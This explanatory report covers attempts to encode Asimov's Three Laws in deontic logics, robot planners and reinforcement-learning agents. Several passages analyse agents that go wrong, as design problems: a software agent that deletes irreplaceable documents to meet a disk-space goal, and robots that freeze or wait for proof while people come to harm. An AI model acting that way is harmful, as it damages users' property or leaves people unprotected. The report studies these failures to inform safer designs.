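# Implementing Asimov-Style Laws in Robot Controllers and Formal Logics

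## The Three Laws and what a program would need to obey them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. In order of priority, they require a robot to keep human beings from harm, obey them, and preserve itself. Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first published them in "Runaround", a 1942 magazine story. He said he had grown tired of plots in which a robot destroys its maker, and wanted robots that were clearly the work of engineers. The laws soon drew interest outside fiction. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as a long thought experiment in system design, and noted that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, said his fascination with robots began when he read Asimov as a teenager.

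Since the 1990s, computer scientists and roboticists have implemented parts of the laws as formulas in logics of obligation, constraints in planning programs, simulators on board small robots and, recently, plain-language instructions for robots run by a language model. They wanted a short, familiar set of rules on which to test a method, and few of them meant the laws as a serious ethics for machines. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) grant that Asimov spent many stories exposing the weaknesses of his own rules, but they hold that some problems appear only when somebody has to write the program. The attempts are useful mainly for showing which problems those are.

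### The text and its structure

The First Law begins with a prohibition, "A robot may not injure a human being". The inaction clause that follows, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", adds a duty to rescue, so a robot also violates the law if it fails to prevent harm it did not cause.

The two halves of the First Law need different machinery. An engineer can enforce the prohibition with a filter that rejects any action that would hurt someone, but a filter can't produce a rescue that the robot's software hasn't already proposed. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues conclude in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that the ethical part of a robot must be able to generate protective actions itself, as well as judge those proposed by the rest of the software. The inaction clause also removes a default that engineers like to rely on, which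 is to stop the machine when it runs out of information. Stopping is usually allowed under a bare prohibition, but it may violate the inaction clause. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) likewise argue, against people who would forbid machines to act in disputed cases, that a decision not to act also has a moral side.

The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third requires it to "protect its own existence", unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. An order to injure somebody therefore has no force, so an owner cannot use the robot as a weapon or an accomplice, and the robot may not defend itself by hurting an attacker. The robot's survival also ranks below obedience. On Clarke's reading, a person could order a robot to submit to dismantling,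 or even to dismantle itself, unless somebody would come to harm as a result.

Taken literally, the exceptions put the laws in strict priority, so no gain on a lower law can outweigh any loss on a higher one. Suppose a program gives each candidate action three numbers: *h* for the harm to people that would follow, *d* for the disobedience involved and *s* for the damage to the robot. Action A beats action B if *h*(A) < *h*(B). If the two harms are equal, the program compares *d*, and if those are also equal, it compares *s*. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, and dictionaries use the same method to order words letter by letter.

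This settles any conflict between two different laws if somebody can supply the numbers, but it works less well when the two halves of the First Law conflict. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches up a girl, Gloria, to save her from a tractor, and knocks the breath out of her. He breaks the First Law's ban on injuring humans if that ban is absolute, but he would have broken the inaction clause by leaving her there. A program can permit Robbie's action only if *h* measures the injuries a robot inflicts and the injuries it fails to prevent on one scale. Under strict priority, the smallest difference in *h* also overrides every order and any damage to the robot. Clarke observes that in the stories there is often no action without some risk to a human, so a program that counted every slight risk as harm would rarely reach the Second Law.

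### "Runaround"

The story that introduced the laws is about a conflict between the Second and Third Laws. On Mercury, Powell and Donovan need selenium to repair the photocells their life support depends on, and Donovan sends the robot SPD-13, "Speedy", to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy does not return, and the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

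Powell eventually works out why. The selenium pool is near a danger to the robot that nobody had foreseen. Speedy was an expensive model, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, while Donovan had given his order casually, which weakened the pull of the Second. Speedy approaches the pool until self-preservation outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs self-preservation, so it ends up circling at the distance where the two are equal. The men try to break the pattern by putting oxalic acid, which could destroy the robot, in Speedy's path, but it only shifts to a new route where the two Laws balance again. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy comes to save him because the First Law overrides the other two.

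Strict priority could not produce this loop, because if obedience simply outranked self-preservation, Speedy would have gone straight to the pool despite the danger. The loop requires laws that act as forces of adjustable strength. In a simple model, the order pulls the robot inward with a constant strength *o*, and the danger pushes it outward with a strength *p*(*r*) that grows as the distance *r* to the pool shrinks. The robot then hovers at the distance where *p*(*r*) = *o*. The acid changes *p*, which moves the point of balance but does not remove it. The story therefore uses two different rules for settling conflicts, weighing the Second Law against the Third but letting the First override both, and a programmer has to choose between them.

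### What a program has to have

Asimov's fictional robots already have most of the difficult parts built in. Before a real program can apply any of the laws, it needs at least a way to recognise human beings, a definition of harm, a forecast of what each available action would lead to, and a rule for choosing among the actions.

To obey the First Law, a robot must recognize humans, and whoever defines "human" decides whom the law protects. Clarke points to one of the novels, in which a maker could narrow the definition, for example by accent, and so turn obedient robots against everyone outside it. Research programs mostly avoid the problem by stipulating which agents are human. Alvarez and colleagues built a simulated world of 15 by 15 squares, some of them lava, in which a human is any agent that belongs to a software class called Human. A physical robot has no such label to read and must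 rely on its sensors.

Harm is harder to define. Clarke lists death, mortal danger, lesser injury and hurt feelings, and recalls Asimov's mind-reading robot, which tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. The lava world uses simple definitions. A robot injures a human by moving into the human's square, allows harm by letting the human step onto lava, and commits inaction by not trying to stop it. Alvarez and colleagues still thought the concept was underspecified. A robot could keep its owners safe by never letting them leave the house, and no law would forbid it. One could count lost autonomy or privacy as harm, but people disagree about when help becomes interference, so the definition would have to vary from user to user. The laws would then lose the simplicity and universality that made up much of their appeal.

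The third requirement follows almost directly from the wording of the inaction clause. To know whether it is *allowing* someone to come to harm, a robot must predict what will happen if it stays out of the way and what will happen if it steps in. Both predictions depend on what the person does next. The robot in the lava world does not know where the human is going. It has only the direction the human is facing and the distance to the nearest lava, so it sometimes blocks a person who was heading for a safe square beside a dangerous one. Shortening the warning distance would reduce needless interventions, but more rescues would start too late.

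The rule for choosing whom to save has to cover ties as well as rankings. When two humans in the lava world are in equal danger, the program sends the robot to whichever comes last in its list. That choice is ethically arbitrary, but a robot that doesn't commit to a choice can do worse. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues tested a physical robot that wavered between two endangered figures and sometimes saved neither, as he described on the robotics site Robohub.

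To obey the Second Law, a robot must also distinguish an order from a passing remark and work out what the speaker meant. In one story Clarke discusses, a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a man, so it bends the bar and wrecks the controls of an experimental spaceship.

Designers must also decide where in the machine to put a law. In a logic, the law is a formula, and a reasoning program checks whether a proposed behaviour is consistent with it. In a planner, a program that strings actions together to reach a goal, the law is a condition that rules out some plans. A separate ethical layer, outside the ordinary control software, scores or blocks candidate actions before the robot executes one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) favour this arrangement in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, partly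 because engineers can inspect the layer on its own. A low-level controller, which turns tasks into motor commands, can hold a law as a reflex, like the one that stops a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of a staircase.

Where a program implements a law can change what the law means. Alvarez and colleagues never wrote the Third Law as a rule. They left it to the route-finding code, which avoids lava, so their robot never has to choose between itself and the human, and it cannot sacrifice itself. In effect, the other laws cannot override the Third Law, even though it ranks lowest.

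### Objections to the laws, and why researchers use them anyway

Machine ethics, the field that studies how computers might reason about right and wrong, has no agreed moral theory to program, but Asimov's laws are already written. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that the laws explicitly govern robots and their dealings with people, unlike a general theory such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce. This is the best reason for preferring the laws to a more respected theory. The laws are also already ranked, so the programmer does not have to invent a ranking.

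*The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021) reports that journalists and policymakers frequently say Asimov has already solved the problem of machine ethics. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher who helped found the field, set out to refute this belief in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). One of their objections, as Vanderelst and Winfield report it, is that the laws may conflict. This objection is not very strong against conflicts between laws, since the exceptions written into the laws rank them, but it is stronger against conflicts within a single law. If two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, Bremner and colleagues concede, the laws offer no way to decide. In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons propose giving robots general ethical principles and letting them apply those principles case by case.

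The roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, objected in 2009 on different grounds. They doubted that a robot's sensors are good enough for it to follow the First Law, and they argued that the laws are directed at the wrong party. Legally, a robot is a product, and liability for an accident falls on the owner or manufacturer. Injured people will look for whoever set the machine up badly or failed to supervise it. Murphy and Woods also pointed out that armies were already arming robots. They objected that the Second Law treats every exchange between a person and a robot as a superior giving orders to a subordinate, although a robot might do better to ignore a hacker. They proposed replacement laws, the first of which forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole arrangement of humans and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards.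 A set of British principles from 2010, which Robohub reprints, likewise makes humans the responsible agents.

A robot might also follow the laws perfectly and still behave badly, a problem neither criticism covers. An article in The Conversation describes a care robot for an elderly person who would rather risk a fall than be watched constantly. If the robot let its user go for a steep walk, it would breach the inaction clause. This is perhaps the most damaging objection, because better engineering makes the problem worse. A robot that can foresee and prevent more dangers will interfere more.

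The researchers who built these systems concede nearly all of this. Bremner and colleagues say they do not regard the laws as a viable code of machine ethics, and chose them as a well-known and straightforward set of rules to illustrate their approach. Vanderelst and Winfield give the laws no special status. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an earlier project in which they used the laws as a "test code of ethics", and mention the laws' "obvious shortcomings". Winfield did not claim that his 2014 robot was ethical in any sense that an ethicist would accept.

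The reply is a good defence of the experiments. The researchers were testing architectures, and a design that can carry out three ranked rules about harm, obedience and self-preservation could presumably carry out a better set. But a successful run is not evidence that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher make clear that they checked their program against the preferences they had chosen, without checking whether those preferences match what the people affected would want. A better set of rules would not remove every difficulty either. Alvarez and colleagues ask whether a robot that tried to save somebody and failed has broken the First Law, and how much effort would have been enough. They expect the same question to arise for any system of absolute laws.

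## Writing the laws as obligations in deontic logic

The most literal way to give a robot one of Asimov's laws is to write it as a formula in deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher Ernst Mally built an early system in 1926, but it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. That would make it unsuitable for a robot, which has to reason about what to do next even when it or the people around it have failed to do what they ought. Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a discipline in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006).

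### The standard axioms

Logicians usually start from one operator, O. If *p* stands for "the person is safe", then O*p* means that the person ought to be safe. Prohibition and permission follow from it. With ¬ for "not", *p* is forbidden if O¬*p* is true, and permitted, written P*p*, if O¬*p* is false. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system, adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary logic:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* brings *q* with it, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
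- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If *p* is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is provable, then O*p* is provable too.

Logicians mostly accept necessitation as a convenience, though it looks odd because nobody has a duty to make logical truths true. Together with K, it gives a rule here called inheritance. If *p* → *q* is provable, necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and K then gives O*p* → O*q*. So if *p* is obligatory, everything *p* logically implies is obligatory too.

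Inheritance gives wrong results for rescues. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1958 that if Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then "Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed" ought to be true. That sentence implies that Smith has been robbed, so by inheritance Smith ought to have been robbed. By the same reasoning, a robot with a duty to rescue a drowning person could conclude that the person ought to be drowning.

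Standard deontic logic can be modeled with possible worlds, which are the different ways things might go. A world is acceptable if everybody in it meets every obligation. Something is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds, and permitted if it holds in at least one. Under axiom D, there is always at least one acceptable world. The logic therefore assumes that duties never conflict, which is a strong assumption to make about the First Law.

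### A robot that acts only on proof

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The proposal doesn't favour any ethical code, so the people in charge first pick one. Engineers translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time and action and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, must then certify each meaningful action as permissible. If it can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers decide.

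Their main argument for this design is that a proof gives more reason to trust a robot than testing does. A robot may pass every test and still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers all the cases its premises describe. This is a real advantage, but the guarantee depends on somebody correctly writing down what is true in the hospital.

The demonstration is set in an imagined intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient who is on life support and expected to recover. It could switch off the life support without authorization to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very costly drug, and it could delay the drug to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues compared four ethical codes, two harshly utilitarian and two closer to common sense, and checked whether the best outcome, in which neither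 robot takes the harmful action, provably follows from each.

| Code | Life-support robot ought to | Pain-relief robot ought to | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | switch it off | (no rule) | No |
| Harsh, extended | switch it off | delay the drug | No |
| Common-sense | (no rule) | give the drug on time | No |
| Common-sense, extended | keep it on | give the drug on time | Yes |

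The proof also needs the assumption that the robots carry out obligations of a certain strict kind. Bringsjord and colleagues say they had implemented and demonstrated the example in earlier work, and they explain how to check it with an ordinary theorem prover by translating the formulas into standard logic. So the method works, but the ethical problem is easy, because the winning code requires exactly the two acts that make up the best outcome and nothing stops the robots from doing both.

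They did not implement Asimov's laws. They quote the Three Laws as an example of a simple code, and explain in a footnote that formalizing them would take a more expressive logic than the one in the hospital example. The footnote does give a sample formula for the First Law:

∀*x* ∀*y* ∀*p* ((Robot(*x*) ∧ Human(*y*)) → (Injurious(*p*, *y*) → O*ₓ*¬*p*))

For every robot *x*, every human *y* and every state of affairs *p*, if *p* would injure *y*, then *x* ought to see to it that *p* does not happen. The formula does not specify who causes the injury, so it covers both the prohibition and the inaction clause. It also does not take into account what the robot can do. Read literally, it requires every robot to prevent every injury to every human being. The formula uses the predicate "Injurious" without defining harm.

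Bringsjord and colleagues want their robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all obligatory ones, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". The hardest cases under the First Law involve such ties and conflicts.

### Two people to save

The derivation below is an illustration original to this report. Two people are drowning at opposite ends of a pool, and the robot has time to reach only one. Let *a* stand for "the robot saves person 1" and *b* for "the robot saves person 2". The box □ means "unavoidably".

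1. O*a*, from the inaction clause.
2. O*b*, from the inaction clause.
3. □(*a* → ¬*b*), because saving person 1 unavoidably means not saving person 2.
4. O*a* → O¬*b*, from line 3 by inheritance.
5. O¬*b*, from lines 1 and 4.
6. ¬O*b*, because line 2 and axiom D give ¬O¬*b*, which contradicts line 5, and a contradiction proves anything.

Line 6 could have been any formula. In ordinary logic, if *X* is true, then "*X* or *Z*" is true for any *Z*. If ¬*X* is also true, "*X* or *Z*" can only be true if *Z* is true. *Z* could be "the robot is permitted to hold person 1 under water". A robot that acts whenever it finds a proof of permission now has one for every action it can describe. It could also prove that every action is forbidden, but it doesn't check for prohibitions before acting.

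The obvious safeguard is to check the formulas for consistency first and draw no conclusions from a contradictory set, but this leaves the robot with no usable proof that anything is permitted. Because it may act only on proof, it stays where it is and both people drown, so it breaks the law the logic was supposed to enforce. Handing the question to human overseers has the same result if they take longer to answer than the swimmers can stay afloat.

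A logician could object to line 4 because strict necessitation applies only to what is provable, and the robot's inability to reach both people is a fact about this pool and this robot. The step is valid in a variant that Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson developed independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O*p* in their approach means that *p* unavoidably holds if all normative demands are met, and the system assumes that they can all be met together. If something is obligatory, whatever follows from it by practical or logical necessity is then obligatory too, and nothing impossible can be obligatory.

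A programmer could avoid the contradiction by entering "not both" as an ordinary fact. The acceptable worlds would then be those in which the robot saves both people, and the actual world would not be one of them. This doesn't help the robot much. The prover permits "save person 1", because whatever is obligatory is permitted. But the robot would actually be saving person 1 *and leaving person 2*, which the duty to save person 2 makes forbidden by inheritance. Saving only person 2 and saving neither are forbidden for the same reason. Whether the prover permits an action therefore depends on how fully the program describes that action in its query.

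People get into such conflicts too. Someone may promise one friend to attend a meeting and promise another to stay away. The encyclopedia discusses this case as Sartre's dilemma. Its natural translation into standard deontic logic is inconsistent, even though the situation itself is coherent.

### One person and a collision

The two halves of the First Law can also conflict when only one human is present. In this second original derivation, a person is about to walk into a hole, and the robot can stop them only by driving into them hard enough to injure them. Let *r* be "the robot keeps the person out of the hole" and *c* be "the robot injures the person by colliding with them".

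1. O¬*c*, from the prohibition on injuring humans.
2. O*r*, from the inaction clause.
3. □(*r* → *c*), because a collision is the only means of rescue.
4. O*r* → O*c*, from line 3 by inheritance.
5. O*c*, from lines 2 and 4.
6. ¬O¬*c*, from line 5 by axiom D, which contradicts line 1.

Asimov's Robbie was in this position when he saved Gloria. Alan Winfield's group has since built a physical robot that rescues by risking a collision. The sample formula from Bringsjord and colleagues produces the conflict by itself, since the fall and the collision are both injurious states that the robot ought to prevent. The programmer could avoid the conflict by declaring that a bruise does not count as an injury when it prevents a broken leg, but that would settle the case in the definition of harm, before the reasoning starts.

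Most people would want to give the robot more nuanced instructions, such as "do not collide with anyone, but if you do, collide slowly". Logicians call the second part a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies once another duty is broken. Standard deontic logic handles these obligations badly, as James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox of 1984 shows. John Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her, which contradicts the prohibition.

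The robot's instructions fail at the same step. A slow collision is a collision, so once the robot has hit somebody, its duty to collide slowly implies a duty to collide. The contradiction appears exactly when the robot needs the extra instruction. The inheritance rule causes the trouble in both examples, but Doe created his predicament by doing wrong, while the robot beside the hole faces its conflict before anyone has broken a rule.

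Bringsjord and colleagues name contrary-to-duty situations as the first of three threats to their method. They use Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox, set in a hospital. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. With K, the first two statements yield a duty to tell the patient, and the last two yield a duty not to, which violates axiom D. Yet all four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. Even if robots always do as they ought, the people they work with won't, and the two general conditions don't cover how a robot should act once something has gone wrong. The other two threats are slow reasoning and the possibility that nobody can state a code for the job in plain language. Bringsjord and colleagues strongly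 recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death work without such a code.

### Conditional duties and ranked rules

Deleting axiom D, the obvious repair, is not enough by itself, because standard deontic logic also lets two obligations combine. O*a* and O*b* give O(*a* ∧ *b*), a duty to save both people at the pool. Saving both is impossible, and an impossible event implies anything, so inheritance makes every act obligatory. Tolerating conflicts therefore also requires restricting either inheritance or the combining of duties, which loses some ordinary inferences. For example, if a robot ought to fetch the bandage and ought to fetch the splint, we would like it to conclude that it ought to fetch both.

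Contrary-to-duty rules need a different change, which is to replace "if the robot collides, then O(slow)" with a conditional obligation, O(slow / collision). This is true when the robot is slow in the best of the courses of events that include a collision. It implies nothing about whether colliding is good. According to the encyclopedia, almost all logicians agree that the ordinary "if" cannot express such duties, but they still dispute what should replace it.

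To act, however, a robot must at some point derive "go slowly" from "given a collision, go slowly". If the logic allows that step without restriction, Forrester's contradiction can return. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) describes another failure, the pragmatic oddity, in which somebody ought to help a friend and also ought to apologize for not helping. Conditional obligations don't resolve the swimming-pool case either, because neither duty to rescue depends on an earlier violation.

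Priorities seem closer to what Asimov had in mind. In a defeasible logic, a rule gives its conclusion unless a stronger applicable rule defeats it. A programmer can write the Second Law's exception in one line by ranking the rule against harm above the rule to obey orders. At the pool, though, the competing duties are two instances of the same rule, so ranking rules cannot decide between them. For the collision, a programmer could split the First Law into a prohibition on injury and a duty to rescue, then rank the two. If the prohibition ranks higher, the robot lets the person fall rather than bruise them, but if rescue ranks higher, it may injure a bystander to reach someone in danger.

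Shea-Blymyer reports a further objection to defeasible rules. If the logic cancels a duty whenever the robot can't fulfil it, an investigator may be unable to tell afterwards whether the robot broke the rule or had permission to ignore it. Another approach, paraconsistent logic, accepts contradictions but doesn't let everything else follow from them, so the pool example would no longer imply that murder is permitted. However, this approach gives up some widely accepted principles of reasoning, and the robot would still have to pick one of two contradictory duties.

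*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines ranked rules with a contrary-to-duty rule in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell was off limits. A coloured sign could change the law. If the sign was green, the cube was permitted to enter the centre, and that permission outranked the ban. If the cube entered the centre illegally, the contrary-to-duty rule required the arm to push it out to the nearest legal cell. A learned model predicted the result of each candidate push, and the planner rejected pushes that would break the law.

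In 400 runs, the version that followed the rules kept the whole cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored them. Many of the failures occurred because the software inferred the cube's position from camera images, so a push predicted to end in a legal cell could end in the forbidden one. Adding a safety margin for this uncertainty raised compliance to 88.7%. Waldner and colleagues also found that one sentence of law could be translated into several different constraints. Keeping the cube out of a cell might apply to its centre or its whole footprint, at each time step or continuously, and the choice drastically changed the compliance rate.

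The experiment also included a direct conflict, in which a red sign created a duty to be in the centre while the general ban still applied. A special rule then forbade the arm to move. Freezing is sensible for an arm pushing a cube, but in a rescue robot the same rule would make the law itself require a breach of the inaction clause.

### Duties built from what the robot can bring about

Standard deontic logic has no agents. O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case but doesn't specify who must bring it about, whereas the First Law is addressed to a robot. Logics of agency add an operator for "agent α sees to it that *p*". *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applied one of these logics, the philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, to self-driving cars.

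The logic treats time as a branching tree. Each complete branch, called a history, is one way events could unfold and has a numerical value for how good it is. An action rules out some histories and leaves others open. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* holds in every history its action leaves open. Action *K* is at least as good as action *L* if, whatever the other agents do, every history *K* leaves open has at least as high a value as every history *L* leaves open. *K* dominates *L* if *L* is not also at least as good as *K*. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal action guarantees *p*.

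If each saved swimmer has a value of 1 and a rescue always works, going left or right is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0. Both rescues are optimal and both guarantee that somebody survives, so the robot ought to save somebody. But going right does not save person 1 and going left does not save person 2, so the robot has no duty to save either one in particular. This removes the contradiction, and the robot may go either way.

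The drawback is that nobody in the pool has an individual claim to rescue. Shea-Blymyer's survey treats this as a weakness of the logic, which cannot effectively express true moral dilemmas or duties that nobody can fulfil. The survey gives the example of a village where holiday cottages must not have a fence, but any fence must be white. These rules are consistent if a fence is only one possibility among others. If a fence is unavoidable, a sensible owner would paint it white, but the logic produces a contradiction. Every optimal action guarantees a fence, so the owner "ought" to have one, which conflicts with the rule against fences.

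In the collision case, a designer might value a fall at 0 and a rescue with a bruise at 0.8. Colliding then dominates standing still, so the robot ought to collide. The rule against injury was never a premise in this reasoning. Obligations in this logic follow from the values, so a designer can't just write down the First Law and expect it to hold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker to test whether a given controller has the obligations its designer intended.

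Their case study was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. They wrote one rule, "Do not hit someone from behind", in two ways. In the stronger version, the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens. This duty lapses if a collision becomes inevitable, which they count as an advantage because the car's objectives update automatically. In the weaker version, the car ought only to refrain from deliberately bringing a collision about. This duty never lapses, but the car satisfies it trivially when a collision is inevitable. The same choice arises for an Asimov-style robot, and neither version would record that someone the robot should have protected was hurt.

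The Mobileye rule closest to the inaction clause requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left it out because they found it too vague to formalize, but they examined Mobileye's position that a car is responsible only for collisions involving itself. A car that brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind it to brake and a third car to hit that one, a collision that doesn't involve the first car. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so a car that is permitted not to refrain from facilitating such an accident is permitted to facilitate it.

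The operator in that argument has the odd effect of removing the First Law's distinction between injuring and allowing harm, so the inaction clause adds nothing. An agent *deliberately* sees to it that *p* if its action guarantees *p* and *p* was not already inevitable. Suppose a robot stands still while somebody walks towards a hole. If the person falls in every history that standing still leaves open, but moving would leave open histories in which they don't, the robot has deliberately seen to it that the person falls. If there is any chance that the person stops in time while the robot stands still, the robot has not seen to the fall at all.

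Obligations can also disappear after a mistake. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that an obligation to make something true at the next moment does not always survive into that moment, though it does if the agent acts optimally in between. A robot that takes a wrong turn on its way to a rescue might therefore no longer be obligated to perform the rescue when it arrives.

### Probable rescues and learning agents

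Dominance can determine whether a robot must attempt a rescue only when the outcomes are nearly certain. Suppose a rescue attempt succeeds 99 times in 100, and a person left alone has a 1-in-100 chance of escaping by luck. The worst result of trying is that the person dies, and the best result of staying put is that they live. Trying therefore does not dominate staying put, so both actions are optimal and the robot has no duty to try.

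A later version, expected act utilitarianism, compares actions by their average value, weighted by probability. If saving a life has a value of 1, trying is now worth 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so the robot ought to try. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also lets formulas include probabilities. An action that leaves both a good and a bad history open does not guarantee the good one, but it can guarantee that the good one has a probability of at least one half. A designer could use this to set a tolerable level of risk, instead of treating every slight danger to a human as harm.

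*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) adds such a duty to a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards. The reward represents the agent's mission, and the duty limits how the agent may pursue it. A home-care robot, for example, might be rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly but still have to respect privacy. The algorithm starts with a policy (a choice of action for every state) that satisfies the duty. It then goes through the states and looks for actions that bring more reward, considering only those that keep the probability of compliance above a threshold.

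The tests were small. In one, a simulated robot on a six-state map had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. The plain algorithm satisfied the constraint but settled on a suboptimal policy. When Makarova and Abbas let it make some random choices, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The duty has strict priority over the mission only until the threshold is met. Beyond that, the algorithm chooses a policy that is 86% safe over one that is 99% safe if the first has a higher reward. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms, the source of both contradictions above, for later work.

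*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that deontic systems typically classify an action as permitted, forbidden or obligatory, while a motor controller adjusts speed and direction continuously. It proposes turning each norm into a numerical degree of compliance that the controller can use. A robot could then prefer a light bump to a heavy one without raising Forrester's paradox. But if the controller adds these degrees together, a gain under one norm can offset a loss under another, which violates the strict priority in Asimov's text.

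## Treating harm as a constraint on plans

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a planner that only checks whether an action would spoil something it has instructions to protect. This requirement is much weaker than the one Bringsjord and colleagues proposed twelve years later, that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is permitted.

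They worried about agents that do exactly what they are told. In one of their scenarios, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered and leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. An ordinary planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal, even one that causes this kind of damage.

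Weld and Etzioni restricted what the agent could express about harm so that it could reason about harm quickly. They also considered three more powerful approaches. If a designer scored every state of the world, the planner would have to look for the best plan and might need to examine all of them. The planner could instead prove in a temporal logic that each action is harmless, which they thought elegant but computationally intractable. Hand-tuned reflexes would have to be re-engineered for every goal, and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their approach was the right way to formalize the First Law, and the paper ends with a long list of open questions.

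### What the planner protects

The planner works under the usual assumptions of classical planning. The agent knows the initial state of the world completely and correctly, every action has predictable effects, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

To protect something, the user writes a dont-disturb constraint containing a condition *C*. This one protects documents:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

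The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* can be any file. The condition holds for a file if it has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk. Deleting a file that has no copy on tape leaves both parts false, so the condition fails.

For the formal definition, let *W*₀ be the initial state and *W*₁ to *Wₙ* the states after each of the plan's *n* actions. A substitution θ replaces the variables in *C* with particular objects, so *C*θ might be about one named file. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every step *j* and every θ:

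if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *Wⱼ* ⊨ *C*θ

Here ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. If the plan leaves the order of some actions open, every order it allows must pass.

The agent therefore has to preserve any protected condition that was true at the start, but it doesn't have to fix those that were false. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a constraint keeps a user's files unreadable to others. If one file is already readable when the agent receives its command, the agent may leave it that way. Under this definition, the agent may also delete its own temporary files. These didn't exist at the start and have no tape copies, so the condition was false for them and the constraint doesn't cover them.

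For some conditions this is too strict. A robot may have to open a drawer to do its job, and its user only wants the drawer closed afterwards. Weld and Etzioni call the weaker constraint restore. A plan for the goal *G* satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ:

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *Wₙ* ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

A restore constraint applies only to the final state, and it does not bind the agent if the goal itself requires the condition to be false. For example, an agent told to restore files to their compressed state must compress each one again after reading it, unless the user asked for an uncompressed file.

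A dont-disturb constraint always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides a restore constraint. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting unsaved documents, it must refuse the order. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it goes ahead. Dont-disturb constraints and the user's goal correspond to Asimov's First and Second Laws. Restore has no counterpart in the laws, and the planner has no rule of self-preservation.

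The definition doesn't mention people or injury either. Harm is whatever the user has listed, so the planner doesn't guard against anything left off the list. All dont-disturb constraints have the same rank, whether they protect a document or a person.

### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner builds a plan by picking a subgoal and looking for an action that would achieve it. Before adding the action, it compares each effect *E* with each constraint *C* and calculates violation(*E*, *C*), the conditions under which *E* would break *C*. The result is "true" if a violation is certain, "false" if there is no conflict, and otherwise a formula. For example, if an action makes *P* false and the constraint protects *P* ∨ *Q*, the result is ¬*Q*, because the action breaks the constraint only if *Q* is also false.

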